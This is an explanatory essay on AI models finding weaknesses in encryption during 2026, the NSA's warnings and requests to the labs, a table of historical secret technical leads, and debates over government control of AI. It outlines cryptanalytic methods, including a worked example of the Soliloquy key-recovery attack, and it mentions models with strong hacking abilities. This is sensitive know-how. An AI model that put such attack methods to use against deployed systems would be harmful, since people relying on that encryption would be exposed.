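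The draft and Lutnick's letter treat remote use differently. Under the draft, a Chinese company would face controls if it installed a restricted model on computers abroad, but not if foreigners used the model through a website or an app. The company could therefore earn money from foreign customers while keeping the model in China.

The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. A government can stop a company from releasing the weights of its next model, but it cannot recall the copies that people already have.

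## July to December 2026: AI finds weaknesses in encryption

Mathematical discoveries are even harder to contain than copies of a model, because other people can make them independently. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found two attacks on encryption methods, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Neither endangered any system in use. By December Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding more serious findings, after consulting the US government about what to reveal.

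### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST was considering it as an additional post-quantum standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos took about 60 hours to find a serious weakness in it.

HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes the grid in disguise, as if someone had turned the paper and drawn slanted axes on it. The private key undoes the disguise, and an attacker without it has to work out how the disguised grid lines up with the plain one.

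Mythos exploited a symmetry, which is a way of moving a lattice, or grid of points, so that every point lands where a point was before. Graph paper, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would allow an attack, but they had not settled whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos found one, which cut the expected work of attacking HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

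HAWK-256 was a deliberately weak version that the designers had offered as a challenge. The larger versions, which they proposed for real use, remained impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but reduced HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. The designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's process the day after Anthropic published, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

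### Seven rounds of AES

The other July result concerned the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the successor to DES and the most widely used cipher of its type. With a 128-bit key, AES scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin, and Mythos attacked a version with seven.

Mythos improved an existing method called a meet-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker stores a huge table of partial calculations and looks for a match with calculations made from the other end. At one stage the attacker had to try 256 possible values and look each one up. Mythos devised a "fingerprint" that comes out the same whichever value is right, so the attacker no longer has to try them all. Each fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but this and some other savings made the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

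The attack is still impractical, because the attacker must first get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take about 1.3 trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assessed both results on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He thought the HAWK attack was very meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard. He saw the AES attack as a small step beyond work from 2013. He also pointed out that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it and seeing that it recovers keys, but experts have to check the argument for the AES attack on paper because nobody can run it. Two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident in a result that Mythos had found in a week.

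Neither project needed much expert guidance. The researcher who supervised the HAWK work was not a lattice specialist and mostly advised on how to organise it. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another showed how to use it. With AES, Claude at first repeatedly concluded that the known attacks could not be improved, and a researcher had to keep urging it to look for something worth publishing. Each result cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

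Green expected AI to make more progress against public-key cryptography than against ciphers like AES. Designers deliberately make ordinary ciphers messy so that they are hard to untangle, but public-key methods need a tidy mathematical structure that lets the owner of the private key reverse the calculation. People have found only a few such structures, and he doubted that enough mathematicians had studied even the older ones for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remained. Mythos had weakened HAWK by making more thorough use of tools that specialists already had, without any fundamentally new mathematics.

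Anthropic had disclosed the attack to HAWK's designers in June and shared advance copies of both results with the US government and industry. It ended its July post by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that mattered immediately.

### Rumours and four theoretical papers

The labs and the government were already discussing that question in private, or soon would be. VandeHei reported in December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models, about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. By VandeHei's account, the talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

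The secret began to leak in late November. The timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* starts on 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the labs were withholding cryptographic "bombshells". On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said Anthropic's paper had been described to him, posted a hash of its title. By the next morning someone had recovered the title, presumably by hashing likely guesses until one matched.

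Anthropic published that paper and three others on 30 November. The main one describes a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standards for agreeing keys and for signatures. The work required grows more slowly with key size than it does for earlier methods, but the new attack takes less work only for keys far larger than any in use. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, said that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the weakest approved versions.

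Anthropic had shown drafts to the government and to outside cryptographers. More than 20 of those cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group that weekend to assess the results. Some people thought this caution had done more harm than openness would have. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called it a "failed attempt" at responsible disclosure that had caused needless panic. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) put more of the blame on people who had speculated instead of waiting.

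Glazer had a point about these four papers, since publishing them immediately would have put nobody at risk. But the NSA was worried about other discoveries.

### Two statements on one day

On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had told the government about new findings that weakened "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It said that these findings and quantum computing together posed "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said jointly that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote both statements.

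The statements sound contradictory but can both be true. An attack that only a rich government could afford, against a few chosen targets, would be a significant threat without being a widespread one. The statements also had different audiences, since the NSA was addressing people who run classified and military networks, while the joint statement was meant to reassure everyone else.

The agencies did not identify the companies or the weaknesses. An American official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning was about a discovery that was not in Anthropic's lattice papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

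Britain supported the warning the next day. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, said there had been a discovery that was "new" and "valid" but posed no immediate danger. This was more than the Americans had said, but it may not be independent evidence. GCHQ and the NSA work closely together, and his quoted remarks do not show whether British experts had checked the mathematics themselves.

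The NSA's main advice was to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In June President Trump had told federal agencies to protect their most important systems with post-quantum keys by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031. The NSA now wanted the owners of national security systems to go faster. Those who could not upgrade yet could temporarily use larger versions of older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA also advised isolating and monitoring systems that nobody could fix quickly.

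Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the advice that evening. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027 and aimed to finish most critical systems by the end of March. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said this was "based on new information", according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*.

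### Which algorithms are weak

Outsiders looked for clues in the NSA's technical guidance. The agency had told operators to find and remove several methods that were not approved for national security systems, but did not say that anyone had broken them. Within hours, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These curves include P-256, whose seeds Claude had traced in October, and Curve25519, which many messaging apps use.

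He based his argument on the NSA's list of methods to remove, which included signatures that use 256-bit curves but not RSA, and on the fact that the NSA still allowed the larger curve P-384 as a stopgap. The NSA also did not mention any advance in quantum computing, so the attack presumably runs on ordinary computers.

The difference between the curves would make sense if someone had found a better attack that still needed a lot of computation. The best published attack on ordinary computers takes about 2^128 steps for a 256-bit curve and 2^192 for a 384-bit one. If a new method halved both exponents, roughly as Mythos did with HAWK, breaking the 256-bit curve would take 2^64 steps, which is feasible in a large data centre. Breaking the 384-bit curve would take 2^96, about four billion times as many. Nobody outside knows whether the real weakness is like this.

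A less alarming explanation is that the NSA was repeating an old preference. It had dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015, and nobody has confirmed an attack behind that decision. Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* offers this explanation but notes that an old preference does not explain why the NSA had now added EdDSA, another type of signature, to the list.

The browser makers' reaction supports Valsorda's reading. On 3 December Google announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for websites' identities) whose keys use P-256. Visitors to an affected site will see a full-page warning. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* does not link the decision to the discoveries. Slightly more than half of the hundreds of millions of certificates issued in November contained a P-256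 key, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also began moving away from P-256 but set no date. According to the German blog post *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), its cryptographers wrote that nobody had told them the details. They were assuming a substantial advance, using ordinary computers, against at least one common public-key system, and thought it might be an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets of well-equipped states.

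The evidence about RSA is conflicting. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reports that Prince told people to assume anything using RSA was affected, while Wang cites a Financial Times report that RSA was not affected. The NSA's advice makes a serious break of RSA at larger key sizes unlikely, because the agency probably would not recommend 3,072-bit keys for military networks, even temporarily, if it knew of one.

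If the weakness does affect elliptic curves, forged signatures may be the more urgent problem. In a test of 40 well-known websites reported by Xataka, 37 already used post-quantum methods to agree keys, but none used post-quantum signatures, and 16 signed with P-256. Officials had given signatures a later deadline because an attacker has to forge one at the moment of the attack, and doing so was thought to require a large quantum computer. An attack that works on ordinary computers would remove the reason for the later deadline.

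### The request to pause and the labs' reply

Before the November rumours began, the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause this research or confine it to small, tightly defined teams that coordinated with the agency, according to the New York Times and the Financial Times. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* summarises the coverage. The NSA did not immediately respond when the news agency AFP asked about the request. VandeHei also reported it but could not establish whether all the labs had complied.

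Anthropic and OpenAI replied indirectly on 5 December in a joint statement, which both published (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in "the underlying mathematics" and had always existed, but did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not "an immediate threat to the public".

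The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also promised more safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and to finish critical systems sooner.

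The companies did not mention a pause. They defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release and repeated an argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. AFP took this as an apparent sign that the tests were continuing (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The companies may also have accepted a narrower version of the request, since the NSA reportedly also wanted access to the findings restricted.

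In the statement, the companies did not name the algorithms, say how much computing an attack would take, or reveal whether they had found the same weakness, so outsiders have little basis for judging the danger. VandeHei wrote that the labs had not "cracked" encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. His account is consistent with a theoretical weakness that nobody has yet used to recover a real key, but it is a single report without named sources.

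It is also unclear whether an intelligence agency already knew about the attack. Wang suspects that the NSA did, and thinks it spoke up only because AI models could now find the attack too. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which counts slightly against this theory, but an official whose agency already had the attack would probably say the same.

### Would slowing the research help?

The NSA's strongest reason for its request is the risk of theft. Once a lab has written down an attack, a foreign intelligence service can steal the file instead of doing the research, and VandeHei reports that American officials feared China might do this. A smaller team working on isolated computers would be harder to steal from. Each month that an attack stays secret also gives defenders more time to replace vulnerable systems.

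The labs cited the opposing case made by Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and give people time to respond, but distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

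The events of 2026 partly support her. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could well do the same. The HAWK attack cost about as much as a junior researcher's salary. However, both companies used models that nobody else had. If foreign labs need another year to build equally capable ones, a pause could last long enough to matter, because Cloudflare and the two AI companies expect to replace most of their critical systems well before the end of 2027. Outsiders cannot tell how far behind those labs are in this skill.

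A complete pause would also stop useful work, because the same research tests the new standards that everyone is now supposed to adopt. Valsorda took some comfort from Anthropic's lattice papers because they showed that the labs were examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and had found no practical attacks. Without such tests, governments would be rushing everyone to adopt newer mathematics that AI had examined less. Confining the research to secure teams therefore looks easier to justify than stopping it.

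### An old kind of request, an unusual warning

The NSA had made similar requests before. In the 1970s it asked IBM not to discuss sensitive results about DES, and in the 1980s it asked academics to let it review their papers. In 2026 people outside the agency again had the knowledge, and the NSA reportedly asked for restraint instead of ordering it. The companies had more reason to agree than Hellman did in 1977, since they sell to the government and the NSA helps decide how the government treats their unreleased models. Even so, they publicly defended their research within days of the first press reports, whereas IBM's team kept its attack secret for about 18 years.

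The public warning is a much clearer break with the past. IBM and probably the NSA knew of differential cryptanalysis but did not warn the makers of FEAL and other ciphers. The NSA publicly reported CurveBall in 2020, but that was a programming mistake that one company could fix with one update. In December 2026 the agency urged a change to the underlying mathematics before anyone had published an attack.

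The NSA might have said nothing under Hayden's "nobody but us" rule. If VandeHei is right about the computing power required, these weaknesses are much like Hayden's example of one that takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit. But two private companies had found such weaknesses without the agency's help, so the NSA could not expect to be the only one able to exploit them for long. The weaknesses also exposed American banks, companies and government offices, and replacement encryption was ready.

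The agency may also have lost less from the warning than it appears. Later upgrades will not protect internet traffic that has already been recorded if it relied only on a vulnerable method to agree keys. If the labs' findings lead to a workable attack, the NSA could use it on whatever it has already collected and on the many systems that will take years to upgrade. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

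## How long secret leads lasted, and how far the record applies to AI

Nobody outside the NSA can say whether it already knew of the weaknesses that AI models found in 2026, or how long it had known. The dates of many older secrets are better known. The table below measures lead time up to the first open publication. For operations that outsiders could expose but not reinvent, such as the rigging of Crypto AG's machines, it measures up to the first public report.

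| Case | Secret discovery or start | First open equivalent or report | Lead time | Official admission | What ended the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | Early 1944 | ENIAC, February 1946 | 2 years | 1970s | Official release |
| CORONA photographs | August 1960 | Civilian satellite, 1972 (far less sharp) | About 12 years | 1995 | Official release |
| Rigged Crypto AG machines | By 1967 | Newspaper report, 1995 | About 28 years | 2020, by Switzerland | Leaks |
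| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | 1976 | About 6 years | December 1997 | Rediscovery |
| Cocks's encryption method | November 1973 | RSA, 1977 | Nearly 4 years | December 1997 | Rediscovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | 1992, by IBM's team | Rediscovery |
| Laser guide star | 1981 | 1985 | 4 years | May 1991 | Rediscovery, then official release |
| Flaw in SHA-0 | By 1995 | 1998 | At least 3 years | Never explained | Rediscovery |
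| Bulk telephone records | October 2001 | Newspaper report, May 2006 | Under 5 years | June 2013 | Leak |
| Suspected backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG | By 2006 | Conference talk, August 2007 | 1 to 2 years | Never | Rediscovery, then leak |
| EternalBlue | By 2012 | Microsoft's fix, March 2017 | About 5 years | Never | Theft |
| Attack on Soliloquy | 2010 to 2013 | 2014 | 1 to 4 years | October 2014 | Official release |
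| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 2 months | Not concealed | Commercial release |
| Encryption weaknesses found with AI | 2026, exact dates withheld | None yet | Still running | December 2026, in outline | Not yet ended |

Leaving out the two surveillance operations and the unfinished case, the median lead is about four years. Secrecy usually lasted much longer. GCHQ stayed silent about public-key encryption for more than two decades after its lead ended, even though the idea was publicly available by then. Its lead on a working method was less than four years, shorter than its lead on the idea.

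Most of the cryptographic leads ended when outsiders made the same discoveries independently. Outsiders could not use mathematics to discover who owned Crypto AG, so that secret lasted until people disclosed it. Exposing the back door in Dual_EC_DRBG took both independent discovery and a leak. After the Snowden documents appeared, NIST asked a group of mathematicians and computer scientists to investigate. The group concluded that NIST lacked independence and had followed the NSA's wishes uncritically, according to Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency’s cryptography ‘back door’, say scientists*.

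### Is the NSA decades ahead?

In an online argument about whether secrecy could protect a lead in AI, one participant put the NSA's lead in cryptography at roughly 30 years. Another offered to bet 15 to 1 against that, but thought a general lead of three years was plausible, and perhaps ten in a narrow subject that few outsiders studied. In a later reply, a participant conceded that 30 years was too high, but still expected a significant gap in codebreaking and one of about two years in hacking.

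Colossus and GCHQ's discovery of public-key encryption each stayed secret for about thirty years, nearly twice the longest technical lead in the table. People who hear that GCHQ revealed a 1970 discovery in 1997 can easily mistake 1997 for the year the public caught up.

The sceptic also argued that IBM invented differential cryptanalysis, so the NSA had no lead over industry. That is possible, but nobody has established whether the NSA already knew of the attack when IBM's team found it.

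Glenn Stahly, an NSA mathematician, described a shrinking lead in his classified 1988 history of the agency's mathematical codebreaking. Moreau (2019), in *NSA FOIA*, quotes his complaint that academics were "slowly but surely discovering our secrets" and the conclusion that "our lead is bound to diminish." Stahly saw software as a further threat, because users can replace a cipher program overnight and leave codebreakers little time to develop an attack. But secure ciphers are hard to design, so he also expected frequent changes to sometimes produce very weak ones.

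The NSA released a censored copy of Stahly's history in 2019 and a slightly less censored one in 2025. A reader of Schneier's (2025) *The NSA's "Fifty Years of Mathematical Cryptanalysis (1937–1987)"* noticed that the censors had blacked out all of page 13 but left the index intact. According to the index, the page covers Turing, Tutte, the chi and psi wheels, and Tunny, the British codename for the Lorenz cipher. GCHQ had published its full report on that cipher 25 years earlier. The page may describe a method missing from that report, or the censors may have blacked out material that was already public.

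An NSA cryptographer who attended the Eurocrypt conference in 1992 was less worried than Stahly. In a report quoted in Aaronson's *What does the NSA think of academic cryptographers?*, the cryptographer found almost nothing there of interest to the agency and added "this is good news!" The cryptographer praised the scholarship but thought academics were working on very different questions. If so, a single number of years is a poor measure of the gap, since academics could be ahead on their questions while the NSA was ahead on its own. In 1994, an article in *CRYPTOLOG 126*, an internal NSA journal, acknowledged that codemakers and codebreakers outside the agency were becoming more sophisticated mathematically. The agency had been inviting talented young mathematicians to spend the summer working on its problems.

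In 2010, Brian Snow, a former technical director at the NSA, estimated that the agency was "a handful of years" ahead in cryptography, after a huge gap in the 1980s, according to Slashdot's *NSA Still Ahead In Crypto, But Not By Much*. He was hardly neutral, but he had more reason to exaggerate the lead than to understate it. He also said the agency has a lasting advantage because its staff can read everything academics publish.

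### Soliloquy, a secret design that failed

A failed GCHQ project allows a comparison of secret and open research on almost the same problem. In 2007 GCHQ's mathematicians designed Soliloquy, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Between 2010 and 2013 Peter Campbell, Michael Groves and Dan Shepherd worked out how a quantum computer could break it, and GCHQ cancelled the project, as The Register (2014) reported.

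Soliloquy's private key is a small number, g, and the public key describes the lattice made up of all the multiples of g. The scheme uses a number system that extends the whole numbers. A simple example of such a system is the set of numbers a + b√2, where a and b are whole. Some numbers in the set, called units, have a reciprocal that is also in the set. Multiplying g by a unit gives a number with the same multiples, so an attacker who works backwards from the lattice will usually find g multiplied by a large unit.

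Suppose g is 5 + √2. One unit is 17 + 12√2, whose reciprocal is 17 − 12√2. Multiplying g by this unit gives 109 + 77√2, which produces the same lattice but is no use as a private key because it is too large. The attack has two stages:

1. Find any number that produces the lattice, such as 109 + 77√2. A quantum computer could do this quickly, while an ordinary one would take much longer.
2. Remove the unit. Apart from their signs, all the units in this example are powers of 1 + √2. The attacker divides 109 + 77√2 by its partner, 109 − 77√2, and gets about 2,064. Each factor of 1 + √2 multiplies this ratio by about 5.83. The logarithm of 2,064 divided by the logarithm of 5.83 is 4.33, which rounds to 4. Dividing 109 + 77√2 by the fourth power of 1 + √2 leaves 5 + √2, the private key.

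The rounding gives the right answer only because the private key was small. The real scheme has many independent units, so rounding means finding the nearest point in a second lattice with many dimensions, which is normally very hard. GCHQ's mathematicians realised that, for the kind of numbers they had chosen, a simple formula gives a set of units that makes the nearest point easy to find.

In 2010, the academics Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren presented a scheme that relied on the same problem. Bernstein's *Soliloquy* (2015) found no relevant difference between their design and GCHQ's, so GCHQ had been about three years ahead. Other academics based another proposal on the same weak foundation in 2013, when GCHQ either knew how to break it or was close to knowing.

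The attack did not threaten lattice cryptography as a whole. In the discussion Bernstein started, the cryptographer Chris Peikert explained that most schemes rely on more general problems and come with proofs linking their security to those problems. Soliloquy had no such proof. But GCHQ's paper cast doubt on some of the most efficient designs, as the Benton Institute's *A Tricky Path to Quantum-Safe Encryption* noted. GCHQ's paper left out nearly all the details of the second stage, so experts were skeptical of the attack until GCHQ's mathematicians helped them check it.

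Bernstein (2022) later accused GCHQ of suppressing the attack until most of it was public. By 2014 academics had published the quantum part, and the main piece still missing was the observation about units, which he thought outside researchers could have overlooked for years. GCHQ never explained its timing. By its own dates, it waited about four years if it had the full attack in 2010, but only about a year if it finished the work in 2013. Hardly anyone was using such schemes, so the silence mainly wasted academics' time.

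### What the table leaves out

Like any record of secrets, the table omits both the discoveries that agencies still keep secret and those that outsiders soon matched. Galison's *Removing Knowledge* suggests that there may be much more classified knowledge than open knowledge, so historians may be studying only a small part of what is known. But a fair average would also include negative leads, such as the knapsack scheme, which academics invented before the agencies did.

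Snowden copied his documents in bulk rather than choosing them for their historical interest, so they are a partial check on the rest of the record. The published documents contain many accounts of weakened products and mass collection, but no general method for breaking a major modern cipher. This is weak evidence against a lead of several decades, but it does not rule one out, since Snowden may not have had access to the NSA's most closely guarded mathematics.

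### Does openness win in the end?

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that even a successful secret programme eventually falls behind. In an essay for the Foresight Institute, a group interested in future technologies, Kantrowitz (1989) drew on Niels Bohr's idea that openness is the best weapon of a democracy. The physicist Edward Teller, who supported military research, had cited the same idea in *Secrecy in Science* (1987).

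In Kantrowitz's account, science advances when people propose unexpected ideas and others find the mistakes in them. A newcomer with an odd idea normally has to win support outside the organisation first, which secrecy prevents. Secrecy also protects what he called "cherished" errors, which powerful people have reasons not to correct. Critics attack such errors in print in open science, but in a secret project the dispute becomes political and the side with more influence wins. The damage grows as people learn that they can use secrecy to hide waste or outmanoeuvre rivals. He thought this gradual decline explained why secrecy had worked in the Second World War, when the organisations were new and still had the habits of open science.

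Kantrowitz's example was Bobby Inman's campaign against open research in cryptography. He pointed out that Inman, in his warnings, assumed the best experts working in secret abroad would miss things that a small open group would find. If so, the NSA's experts might miss them too. Kantrowitz proposed letting secret programmes continue while paying for separate open research on the same subjects, and he named AI among the technologies that would need more openness.

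*Thoughts on the weapon of openness* objects that Kantrowitz gave few examples to support this argument, and that private companies also develop products in secret but do not seem to decay as he predicted. In the comments, one reader accepted that secrecy has drawbacks but saw no sign that they grow. The NSA and many defence contractors have worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse. The same reader suggested judging each case by whether publication would help well-meaning people more than dangerous ones.

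The cases in the table only partly support Kantrowitz. Telephone metadata collection fits his idea of a cherished error, since officials praised it for years before independent reviewers found that it had achieved almost nothing. But GCHQ had been working in secret for decades when Ellis, Cocks and Williamson made their discoveries, and the Air Force's laser guide star work succeeded while staying secret for ten years. There is good evidence that secrecy slows the correction of mistakes, but much less evidence that it steadily ruins an organisation.

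### Predictions of state control

Most writers who compare AI with earlier secrets are thinking of the Manhattan Project. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials would be asking whether the United States needed a government-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and that they would decide it did. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a project.

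*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a more gradual takeover. The government grows closer to one leading company, at first through contracts and security staff. In one of the two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to give that company most of its rivals' computing power.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a government could, without nationalising any company, buy so much of the necessary computing power that nobody else could train a leading model. It also warns that a careless government project could harm national security more than leaving development in private hands. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that other countries may fear a national project will produce AI for use against them, and considers a partnership between allied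 governments and companies as an alternative.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers a rule, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, that would let agencies classify AI research done outside the government. The case of *The Progressive* left open whether the First Amendment allows the government to make people's own ideas secret, and such a rule would raise that question again.

Aschenbrenner was right that government control of AI would become a serious question. By December 2026 Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but no government-run project was publicly known. Sam Altman had said it might be better if the government built AGI, but he did not think this very likely on the current path (Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*). The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*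 predicts that the choice in both capitals will depend on how dangerous officials think AI has become and how suddenly it improves.

Predictions of softer control have come closer to what happened. Some analysts expected the government to add one power after another until regulation was hard to distinguish from ownership. Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) describes a similar pattern across military industry. The government became the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, told defence contractors to stop buying back their shares, and blacklisted Anthropic.

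*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that commercial and national security AI will split permanently, with the most important advances on the military side. It cites the purchase that put Grok, Elon Musk's AI model, inside a company that already works for the military. There is little sign of this split so far. In 2026 the NSA was reportedly using a model of the same class as one Anthropic soon sold to the public.

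Some people want public control of AI for reasons other than secrecy. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder argues that governments should control AI as they control nuclear technology, because AI's developers describe it as comparably dangerous. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) proposes turning the companies into democratically controlled national laboratories if investors abandon them, so that the public keeps the benefits.

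### The six methods in 2026

Governments have used most of their older ways of holding back technical advances on AI, with mixed results.

Concealing their own discoveries is the least promising approach for governments, because companies build the leading models and made the cryptographic discoveries of 2026. An agency could still use a rented model to make discoveries that its supplier never sees.

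A success against a particular target remains much easier to conceal. If the NSA uses one of the new weaknesses to read a foreign government's recorded messages, outsiders will not discover this by improving their own models. The best-kept secrets about AI in the coming years may well be of this kind, as Ultra was in its time.

The US government acted faster to restrain outsiders than it had in the 1970s, but the results were less lasting. One letter led to the shutdown of two models within hours, and the Commerce Department withdrew it after 18 days. The NSA's reported request for a pause helped keep the details of the new attacks secret, while the companies publicly defended their research.

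No known case in AI matches Crypto AG. But a hidden weakness in an AI model might be difficult to find, because even its developers do not fully understand how it works. Buyers can test a model, as the Pentagon tests new versions of Claude, but tests may miss the weakness, as some Crypto AG customers' tests did.

With software flaws, AI makes it easier to build up a secret stock and harder to keep each flaw exclusive.

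Early access has worked most smoothly because companies want the government's business and its advice on security. It also gives the shortest leads, a month or two in the known cases. If Axios is right that officials have secretly blocked some models, other leads may have lasted longer.

### Why AI is harder to keep secret, and why some of it is easier

The US government started the atomic bomb project, ran it and understood the science. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* considers this the crucial contrast with AI, which private companies started and still control. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* adds that the head of an AI company can decide to release a powerful model to everyone, which has no equivalent in nuclear weapons. A company can keep secrets as well as an agency can, but it has to earn money from its discoveries, normally by selling them.

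Rivals also catch up quickly. OpenAI started a similar programme, Daybreak, five weeks after Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the disclosure of software flaws. Between 1 and 3 September, three leading labs announced or restricted models with strong hacking abilities. *Policy Pulse* reported that OpenAI gave one of them, GPT-6 Astra, the highest danger rating on its own scale after the model found two zero-days during testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *The AI Security Landscape* that such progress was predictable, since Mythos's score of 93% on one test is only slightly above the existing trend.

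AI labs keep pace with one another partly because they use similar chips and methods and hire from the same small group of researchers. GCHQ's lead in public-key encryption lasted years because hardly anyone outside the agency was looking for such a method. Today several companies are spending billions of dollars looking for the same improvements in AI, so a discovery is more likely to put one of them ahead by weeks or months than by years.

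Governments can control the training of AI models more easily than they can control mathematics. Cocks worked out his encryption method in half an hour with no equipment, whereas training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments can count chips, restrict their export and spot large data centres by satellite. The need for chips and data centres would also make a secret state project hard to hide from rivals, though its results might not be hard to hide.

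Once a model exists, this advantage largely disappears. Someone with access can use it to look for a new attack for far less than it cost to train, as when Mythos weakened HAWK for about $100,000. A thief who copies the model's weights gets all of its current abilities and needs only enough computers to run it. A spy who stole the plans for Colossus would still have had to find thousands of valves and people who could make them work together.

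A lab's model weights do not contain everything its staff know. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* emphasises tacit knowledge, the practical skill that staff have never written down. A government that seized a lab could run its latest model, but might struggle to build the next one if the researchers left. Stolen weights could likewise close the gap for a foreign thief for a few months, but the thief would then have to make new progress alone or steal again.

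Delay also costs more than it did for most earlier technologies. Schneier on Security notes that frontier models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. If a model earns most of its money in nine months, a 30-day wait takes up about a ninth of that time, and the 90 days in the White House's abandoned draft would have taken up a third. Customers also have alternatives. Hindustan Times' *AI wars* reports that large companies have been turning to Chinese open-weight models to save money and keep their data away from the big American labs. The same column predicts that Washington may insist on monopolising the most powerful abilities, leaving weaker models to the wider economy.

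Chinese developers released five major models in a single month early in 2026, while the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. American controls can delay American customers' access to new models, but they give the government a lead over China only while Chinese labs are behind.

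### Rules for disclosing what AI can do

If a dangerous AI ability is unlikely to stay secret for long, the more practical question is who should learn of it first, and how long before others do. Several proposals borrow from coordinated vulnerability disclosure in software security. Under this practice, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the software's maker and normally waits for a fix before publishing the details.

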